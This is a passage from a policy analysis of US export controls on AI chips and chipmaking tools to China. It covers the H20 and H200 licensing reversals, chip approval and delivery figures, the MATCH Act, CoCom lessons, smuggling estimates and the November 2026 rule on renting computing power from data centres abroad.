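The H200 and the H100 have the same score, which is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit and 6.7 times the H20's score. The H200's advantage over the H100 is its memory, which the 2022 and 2023 limits did not cover.

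### Why memory bandwidth matters

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's internal numbers, or weights, from memory. If it is writing a single reply, the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the top speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read them all about 48 times a second, an H20 57 times and an H200 69 times. The H20 is a fifth faster than the H100 at this task, though its score is only 15% as high.

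Operators usually have a chip write many replies at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. Each token needs about two operations per weight, and the H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it can't exceed about 2,100 tokens a second on this model, however many users it serves. The H100 passes that figure at about 44 simultaneous replies, and its ceiling is 6.7 times the H20's. In practice the H20 stays competitive at larger numbers of simultaneous replies than this suggests, because a chip must also read a separate record of each conversation, which takes more bandwidth as conversations grow. Training processes large amounts of text in parallel and depends mostly on arithmetic speed, so the H20 is far behind the H100 there.

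The omission became more serious over time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Memory therefore increasingly limits how much of that computing power a chip can use. Developers also began to get better results by letting models write much longer chains of reasoning, which made chips that run models well more valuable than they were when BIS chose its measure.

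A fixed threshold gets stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. At a doubling time of 1.43 years, the best chip improves about sevenfold in four years, and a buyer limited to chips just under the threshold falls behind by that factor.

### Counting chips by country

A limit on each chip's performance does not limit how many chips a country can buy. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on "AI diffusion" that would have capped total purchases for much of the world. Eighteen close allies faced almost no limits. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred. About 120 other countries each received an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and companies that met security conditions could apply for more. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models.

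The caps were meant to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries and to stop China from getting chips through third countries. They also put EU members such as Poland and Portugal in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Without the caps, US rules limited the quality of the chips most countries could buy much more than the quantity.

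### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

The Trump administration first tightened the rules for China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth now needed a licence. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments. In July, during a wider bargain over rare earths, the administration said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China.

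After the reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. As a result, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December President Trump offered a much better chip, the H200. The United States would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers and would take 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. It moved chips with a score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so memory became part of the test. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is much closer,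 with a score of 20,800 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

An applicant has to certify, among other things, that

- the sale will not delay any order from a US customer or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to US customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
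- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the shipment, or a sample of it.

The second condition limits quantity as well as quality. US buyers are moving to newer chips, so American sales of the H200 will eventually stop growing, and China's allowance will stop growing with them.

The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing and then export them. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

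Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If both countries had equal numbers of chips and software efficiency improved sixfold a year, the larger gap would equal about 21 months of progress and the smaller one about eight and a half. Both estimates probably overstate the difference for training. A chip 3.54 times above the H200 would score about 56,000, which Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra reaches only with 4-bit numbers. Most training uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, with which the Blackwell Ultra's advantage over the H200 is about 2.5-fold.

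### What reached China

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to between December 2025 and May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

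By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. According to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware), that mostly meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

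By then the Chinese government was holding up sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and that they should favour Chinese processors for running models. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, they had received about 6% of the number that Washington had approved by May.

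The reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure overstated it.

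Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, though Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after Washington issued new export rules, which mainly concern data centres abroad.

### Denying chips or selling them

Two competing aims are behind these reversals. One is to deny China computing power. The other is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and paying the companies that design them.

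Supporters of denying chips to China argue that a lead in AI builds on itself. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that because AI improves other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips. The view has support in both parties. Mast's committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026).

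The best evidence for denying the sales is how badly Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. The sales would also be large compared with the computing power China already has. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15%, against 74% for the United States. The Federal Reserve has described these data as uncertain, but Pham and Scholten doubt that measurement error explains the whole gap. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so a 15% share would be 2.25 million. The 879,000 approved chips would have increased China's total by almost 40%, and the 3.4 million that companies applied to sell would have increased it by about 150%.

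After a classified briefing, Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Their statement is weak evidence for anyone who wasn't at the briefing, since its contents are secret and both men want tighter controls.

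Opponents reply that a high price shows there is a shortage, but not that it will last. The high price also makes every Chinese alternative more profitable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that limits on American sales help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Park's model of the chip war supports Huang, because a ban in the model gives customers a reason to invest in a weaker rival. If Chinese developers keep writing their software for Nvidia's chips, switching remains expensive and Washington can still threaten to withdraw access. Kessler made a similar case for the January rule, saying that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem," according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

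The fall in China's reliance on foreign AI chips since 2021 fits this argument. But China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry in 2014, years before the first controls, so some of the fall would have happened anyway, though nobody knows how much.

The H200 offer is the closest thing to a test of whether selling China a good American chip is enough to keep it dependent. Beijing rationed imports of the chip, even though Chinese industry could not match it for training, and reserved much of the work of running models for domestic processors. Advocates of selling usually leave out that a buyer's government can refuse to be dependent. The test is imperfect because the offer came after three years of bans. Beijing may have been reacting to the risk of another cut-off, and might have behaved differently if the United States had never stopped selling.

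Chinese companies are also less determined than their government to do without American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with US limits, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These are orders, not deliveries, but they suggest Nvidia could keep many customers in China if both governments allowed it. They also show again that a per-chip limit does little to restrict quantity.

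The argument about revenue is weaker than it was. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $17 billion of Nvidia's sales, or 13%, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and that money helps pay for research. But scarce memory and packaging now limit Nvidia's output, so other customers would probably buy most of what it doesn't sell to China. A chip sold to China may even mean one fewer for an American customer. The January rule is meant to prevent this by requiring a certificate about US orders and foundry capacity, but an exporter can hardly prove what its suppliers would otherwise have done with the memory. The government's 25% share of $2.4 billion a quarter is $600 million, too little to matter to a decision about national security.

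The two aims call for different limits. To deny computing power, BIS would set the threshold at or below what Chinese factories can make in quantity, and would limit memory bandwidth and the total number of chips sold as well as TPP. To preserve dependence, it would allow chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones and raise the limit as Chinese chips improved. The H200 suits neither aim well, because it is good enough to add a lot to China's training capacity, but its sale in 2026 came with so many conditions that no buyer could count on a steady supply.

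Pham and Scholten argue that such swings undermine the controls, because denying chips gains time only if enforcement is consistent. They prefer narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them, which would give China less reason to build its own industry. Consistency matters even more for a policy of keeping China dependent, since a company will build on a foreign chip only if it expects to be able to buy the next one. Chinese companies that received their first H200s in August 2026 learned in November that no more were coming.

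## Controlling chipmaking equipment with other countries

A ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China limits the chips it can make, and has longer-lasting effects than a ban on selling it chips. A lithography machine can print chips for decades, and a country that makes its own accelerators needs no licence for them. American officials reached a similar view in the Cold War. The Pentagon's Bucy Report of 1976 argued for controlling the know-how to design and manufacture a product as well as the product itself, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of what Cold War export controls imply for those on China.

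The United States cannot impose such a ban alone, because ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron, a leading maker of etching and deposition tools, is Japanese.

### Which machines the controls cover

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists the main categories of equipment: EUV machines, the better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and advanced tools for depositing films, etching, handling wafers, measuring and testing. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that one might be operating there, but the company denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

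The most advanced DUV machines are immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to gather more light. All use the same wavelength and similar optics, so a single exposure prints features of about the same size on any of them. US rules therefore rank them by overlay, which is how closely a machine can line up one exposure with another. The strictest controls apply to machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Since October 2023, the United States has also restricted machines with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres if they are going to advanced factories.

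Overlay matters because a factory without EUV has to make fine patterns in several passes. Under the Rayleigh criterion, with the figures used earlier, one DUV exposure prints lines that repeat about every 86 nanometres. The factory can print half the lines, etch them, and then print the other half in the gaps. Or it can deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and remove the line itself, leaving two lines in its place. Doing this twice gives four lines for each original, repeating about every 22 nanometres, which is slightly finer than one EUV exposure can print. The second method replaces much of the lithography with deposition and etching, which is one reason the controls cover those tools too. SMIC has used DUV machines to make chips it classes as 7 nm and 5 nm.

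Each extra pass can ruin the chip. With 20 extra passes, 82% of chips survive if each pass ruins 1% of them, but only 54% survive if each ruins 3%. The extra passes also take machine time, so a factory needs more machines for the same output.

Random defects do the most harm to large chips. In the simplest model, if a process yields 90% good phone chips of 100 square millimetres, only 42% of chips the size of Nvidia's H100 would be good. If 70% of the phone chips were good, about 5% of the large chips would be. Designers can raise these yields by switching off faulty parts of a chip. Even so, the 7 nm phone chip that Huawei unveiled in 2023 was weak evidence that China could make accelerators in quantity, though many in Washington took it as proof that the controls had failed.

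High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also depends on etching and deposition. Its makers etch deep, narrow holes through each memory chip and fill them with copper to connect the stacked chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China and added 24 types of chipmaking tool to its control list.

Limits on servicing are the only part of the controls that can affect machines China already owns. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate the tools and replace worn parts. Some experts think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the companies hire many of these engineers in China, and the factories could employ them directly. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. DUV machines regularly need new lasers, which usually come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from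 Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, but nobody knows how well they would work across a whole industry.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to withhold a licence to export ASML's best machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further and barred American companies from supplying or servicing Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to do the same, so their companies could still make sales that American ones could not. The three governments reached a deal in January 2023 but did not publish it.

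In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rules do not name China, and Japan resisted an American request to cover chemicals, which it sells to China in large quantities. In September the Netherlands added a licence requirement for ASML's most accurate immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, and for some deposition tools. It left out two older immersion models that are also accurate enough for repeated patterning, and it let ASML keep servicing machines in China.

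In October 2023, BIS itself brought the two older models under its control by lowering to zero the minimum share of American content that makes an advanced foreign lithography machine subject to its rules. In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for the two models, so it again decided whether they could be exported.

A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". That pressure came from Washington's power to control foreign goods made with American technology. The administration warned its allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. In December 2024, BIS extended its authority to many foreign tools whose only American element might be a single chip, but exempted the Netherlands,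 Japan and other countries with comparable controls.

ASML and Tokyo Electron lost little at first. ASML expected the rules to cut its 2024 sales in China by 10% to 15%. But Chinese factories rushed to buy the equipment that was still legal, and China's share of revenue that year reached 36% at ASML and as much as 44% at Tokyo Electron, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). ASML expects a share of about 20% in 2026, partly because its sales elsewhere have grown so fast. ASML's third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion, and its net profit was €5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

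### The MATCH Act

Many in Congress think the allies have had enough time to match US controls. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, would give them 150 days to do so. They would have to ban sales of the most important tools to all of China and refuse licences to supply or service listed Chinese factories. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that ally's products itself, either directly or by cutting off essential components. The department could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country that was already taking verifiable steps to comply.

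The bill covers all of China because Chinese companies can get around a ban on named buyers by using subsidiaries and front companies. It also lists every factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, so Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC could keep equipping theirs.

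The Dutch government has opposed the bill all year. By June its ministers were making their second trip to Washington in a short period (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but he also said the government was preparing for the bill to pass.

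ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would make Chinese companies build their own machines sooner. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That is most of ASML's business in China, which makes up a fifth of its revenue, or about €9 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales too.

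On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a softened MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the softened version would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) had reported that the Act might be delayed until 2027, but its inclusion in the bill makes that less likely. Neither the House nor the Senate had yet voted on the text, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it.

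### What CoCom suggests about the coalition

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and eventually Australia. Under an informal arrangement that never became a treaty, they met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

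CoCom's members feared the same enemy and belonged to military alliances against it. The controls cost them little, because the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of their trade. Each decision applied to all members at once, so no country's companies lost sales to another member's companies while waiting for that member to adopt the same controls. CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when the United States accepted the short list of controlled goods that its allies preferred.

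The list later grew to include goods such as personal computers, which the Soviet Union could buy almost anywhere. Members requested thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, and each American exception encouraged other members to request their own. Cheating spread in the same way. Toshiba Machine of Japan refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. It and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then supplied equipment that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers.

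The most serious split was over American claims to control other countries' exports. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration used sanctions to try to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the administration withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

Nobody knows how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile, and Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's failure to use the technology it acquired mattered more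 than the controls. But a delay of even two years would matter more in AI than in the Cold War, because even a rival with far less computing power can match the leader's present ability in less time than that.

Lind and Mastanduno expect the coalition against China to be weaker than CoCom. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands. Each government also has its own list of controlled exports. South Korea, for instance, limits some chip exports to comply with American rules but has no such controls of its own. Lind and Mastanduno advise against founding a new CoCom, because a formal organisation would force these countries to choose sides openly.

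ChinaTalk gives reasons to worry less about a repeat of the pipeline dispute. The allies have had years of warning about equipment controls, and a ban would hurt particular companies, whereas European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. ASML also depends on American parts, so the Dutch government could not keep the company exporting just by telling it to ignore Washington. But cutting ASML off from those parts would harm the United States' own chip supply, and frequent use of this power gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. After Washington applied similar rules to satellites, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

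### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI among friendly countries. Unlike CoCom, which existed to deny goods to an enemy, Pax Silica mainly aims to reduce its members' own reliance on China, although its declaration does not name the country. *Pax Silica*, a paper by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts written in early 2026 for a Hungarian foreign policy institute, lists twelve members: Australia, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper predicts that Qatar and the Emirates will contribute mostly money. Taiwan, Canada and the European Union took part without signing the declaration.

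The Netherlands joined the US chip pact in June 2026. Sjoerdsma signed the declaration on a trip to Washington, where he also lobbied against limits on ASML's exports (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Membership evidently does not oblige a country to adopt American export controls.

Byrappa and his co-authors see two large gaps in Pax Silica. First, the most advanced foundries and packaging plants are in Taiwan, which had not signed. Second, China dominates rare earth refining, so even if members mine more of the metals, they still have to send them to China for processing. Filling the second gap will take years of investment, and investors may hold back if they doubt that governments will stay committed. Pax Silica may eventually make its members less vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, and so more willing to join controls, but it doesn't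 restrict what China can buy.

### Signs that a coalition is failing

A surge in purchases before a rule takes effect is the earliest sign. Japan's controls came nine months after the American ones and the Dutch controls eleven months after, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up on DUV machines. In 2024 Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the world's five largest suppliers, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. Some of this was for factories that make older kinds of chips, so the total overstates the stockpiling. But stockpiled machines weaken a control more than stockpiled gas or neon, because a factory uses up a gas in months but can run a machine for many years. The MATCH Act would give Chinese companies another 150 days to stock up, or 240 with the extension.

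When countries' control lists differ, sales move from one country's companies to another's. The Standard's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* describes a House investigation that found ASML and Tokyo Electron greatly increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. The investigation's own report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, adds that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, which was legal because the bans covered only certain Chinese companies. American enforcement also had gaps. BIS put SMIC on its list of restricted companies in 2020 and then granted licences to supply it. Five Chinese companies that Washington had restricted over military ties were among the 30 largest customers of all five toolmakers, three of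 which are American.

Continued servicing is the clearest sign of gaps in the coalition's controls, because it maintains machines that the coalition would no longer let China buy. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Trump administration asked the Netherlands and Japan in early 2025 to impose the same limit, but ChinaTalk found in 2026 that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still maintain advanced tools in those factories.

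## Stopping smuggling and rented computing abroad

AI chips are much harder to track than chipmaking machines. A server with eight of them fits in a crate, and the chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone uses them.

There are three main ways to get round a control on chip sales. A company in a third country can buy the chips and resell them to China, which is smuggling. A company on a US trade restriction list can buy chips through a subsidiary that is not listed. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, which was generally legal at any scale until November 2026.

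### How much computing power gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and one on chips for sale in China.

For one estimate of chip smuggling to China, Epoch AI added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. Epoch AI then assumed that roughly a quarter of all diversion has come to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That would imply a total of over 1.1 million, but the middle estimate is 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached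 China.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer and arrived at 700,000 chips.

The method for counting dealers comes from CNAS, a Washington think tank. In late 2023, CNAS judged that smuggling was still fairly small but would grow. It later estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, so the three results below are not independent.

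| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Trade statistics provide a separate way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the prices in the largest smuggling indictment. Two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, but this gap is about five times Malaysia's figure.

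Renting is probably growing faster than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rental by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. If both forecasts are based on the same total, China would have around 9 million H100 equivalents, about 600,000 of them smuggled, which is no more than Epoch AI thinks had already been smuggled in by 2025.

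Renting also gives China access to better chips than it can buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, notes that US licences reportedly capped H200 purchases at 75,000 per customer. No cap applied to renting, even for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which may not be sold to China.

### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

The Entity List names companies that need a US licence to buy controlled goods. For years it covered only the companies it named, so a legally separate subsidiary could usually keep buying. For example, BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until two years later.

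The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes were added together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was covered. Exporters had to investigate who owned their customers instead of just checking customers' names against the list. But an owner could avoid the automatic rule by reducing its stake to 49%, and ownership records are hard to obtain in many countries.

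BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a truce with China, and the suspension now runs until January 2027. The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because sales of those chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent already need a licence. The bigger gap is in chipmaking tools and less advanced chips, which a listed company's unlisted subsidiary may still be able to buy. This trade is hard to measure because much of it is legal and so produces no indictments to count.

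### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that US controls therefore did not stop a data centre from renting chips to customers who could not have bought them.

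The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits rented computing abroad by regulating the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The bureau will review applications case by case.

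"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure that US rules use to rank chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that share work as a single system count together. The limit equals about 758 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about two months on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100, and would take about five months on 758. The rule therefore still allows the training of a model that size, but not of the largest models of 2026. Running a finished model is harder to limit in this way, because copies can run in unconnected data centres without exchanging data.

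The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

The rule requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in certain countries is not an AI chip, which addresses the weakness that apparently let Huawei obtain TSMC-made chips through another designer.

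BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, published it. Data centres that were already providing more than the limit to the restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives the start date as 90 days after the announcement, but the 90 days apply only to these data centres.

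Such a threat can give a government some leverage over installed compute. BIS cannot remove chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from buying the next generation. The threat is weaker against an operator that doesn't plan to expand. Morrison Foerster also thinks BIS's claims about the legal status of older rental arrangements could be contested, so some operators may challenge them.

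The rule's effect depends largely on how BIS uses its discretion. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which is unusual for one that BIS has to enforce. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) expects Washington to settle somewhere between strict enforcement and bargaining away the controls in talks with China. Case-by-case licensing means Washington could do either without rewriting the rule.

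### Megaspeed

The cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from legal renting. It was founded in 2023, is based in Singapore and has data centres in Malaysia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. But Nvidia's inspectors counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at its sites.

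US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed chips to China, but no court has found that it did. The main evidence is that 50,000 chips are unaccounted for. Most of them seem to be Blackwells, so together they would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. The chips could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site the inspectors didn't visit. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted them. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China, which would reduce its count of alleged diversions by almost 40%.

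The case became a political scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that policymakers are examining whether she is a Chinese government asset. Jensen Huang disputes that she is one. Neither the affair nor the size of the deals shows where the chips went.

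Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while Stan calls it Singaporean. The difference matters legally because a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent would have needed a licence for its chips all along. If Megaspeed is Singaporean, it could have bought them legally and rented them all to Chinese customers. Now it would need a licence to import more advanced chips into Malaysia, and another to keep serving Chinese customers above the limit.

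### Inspectors, customer checks and chips that report their location

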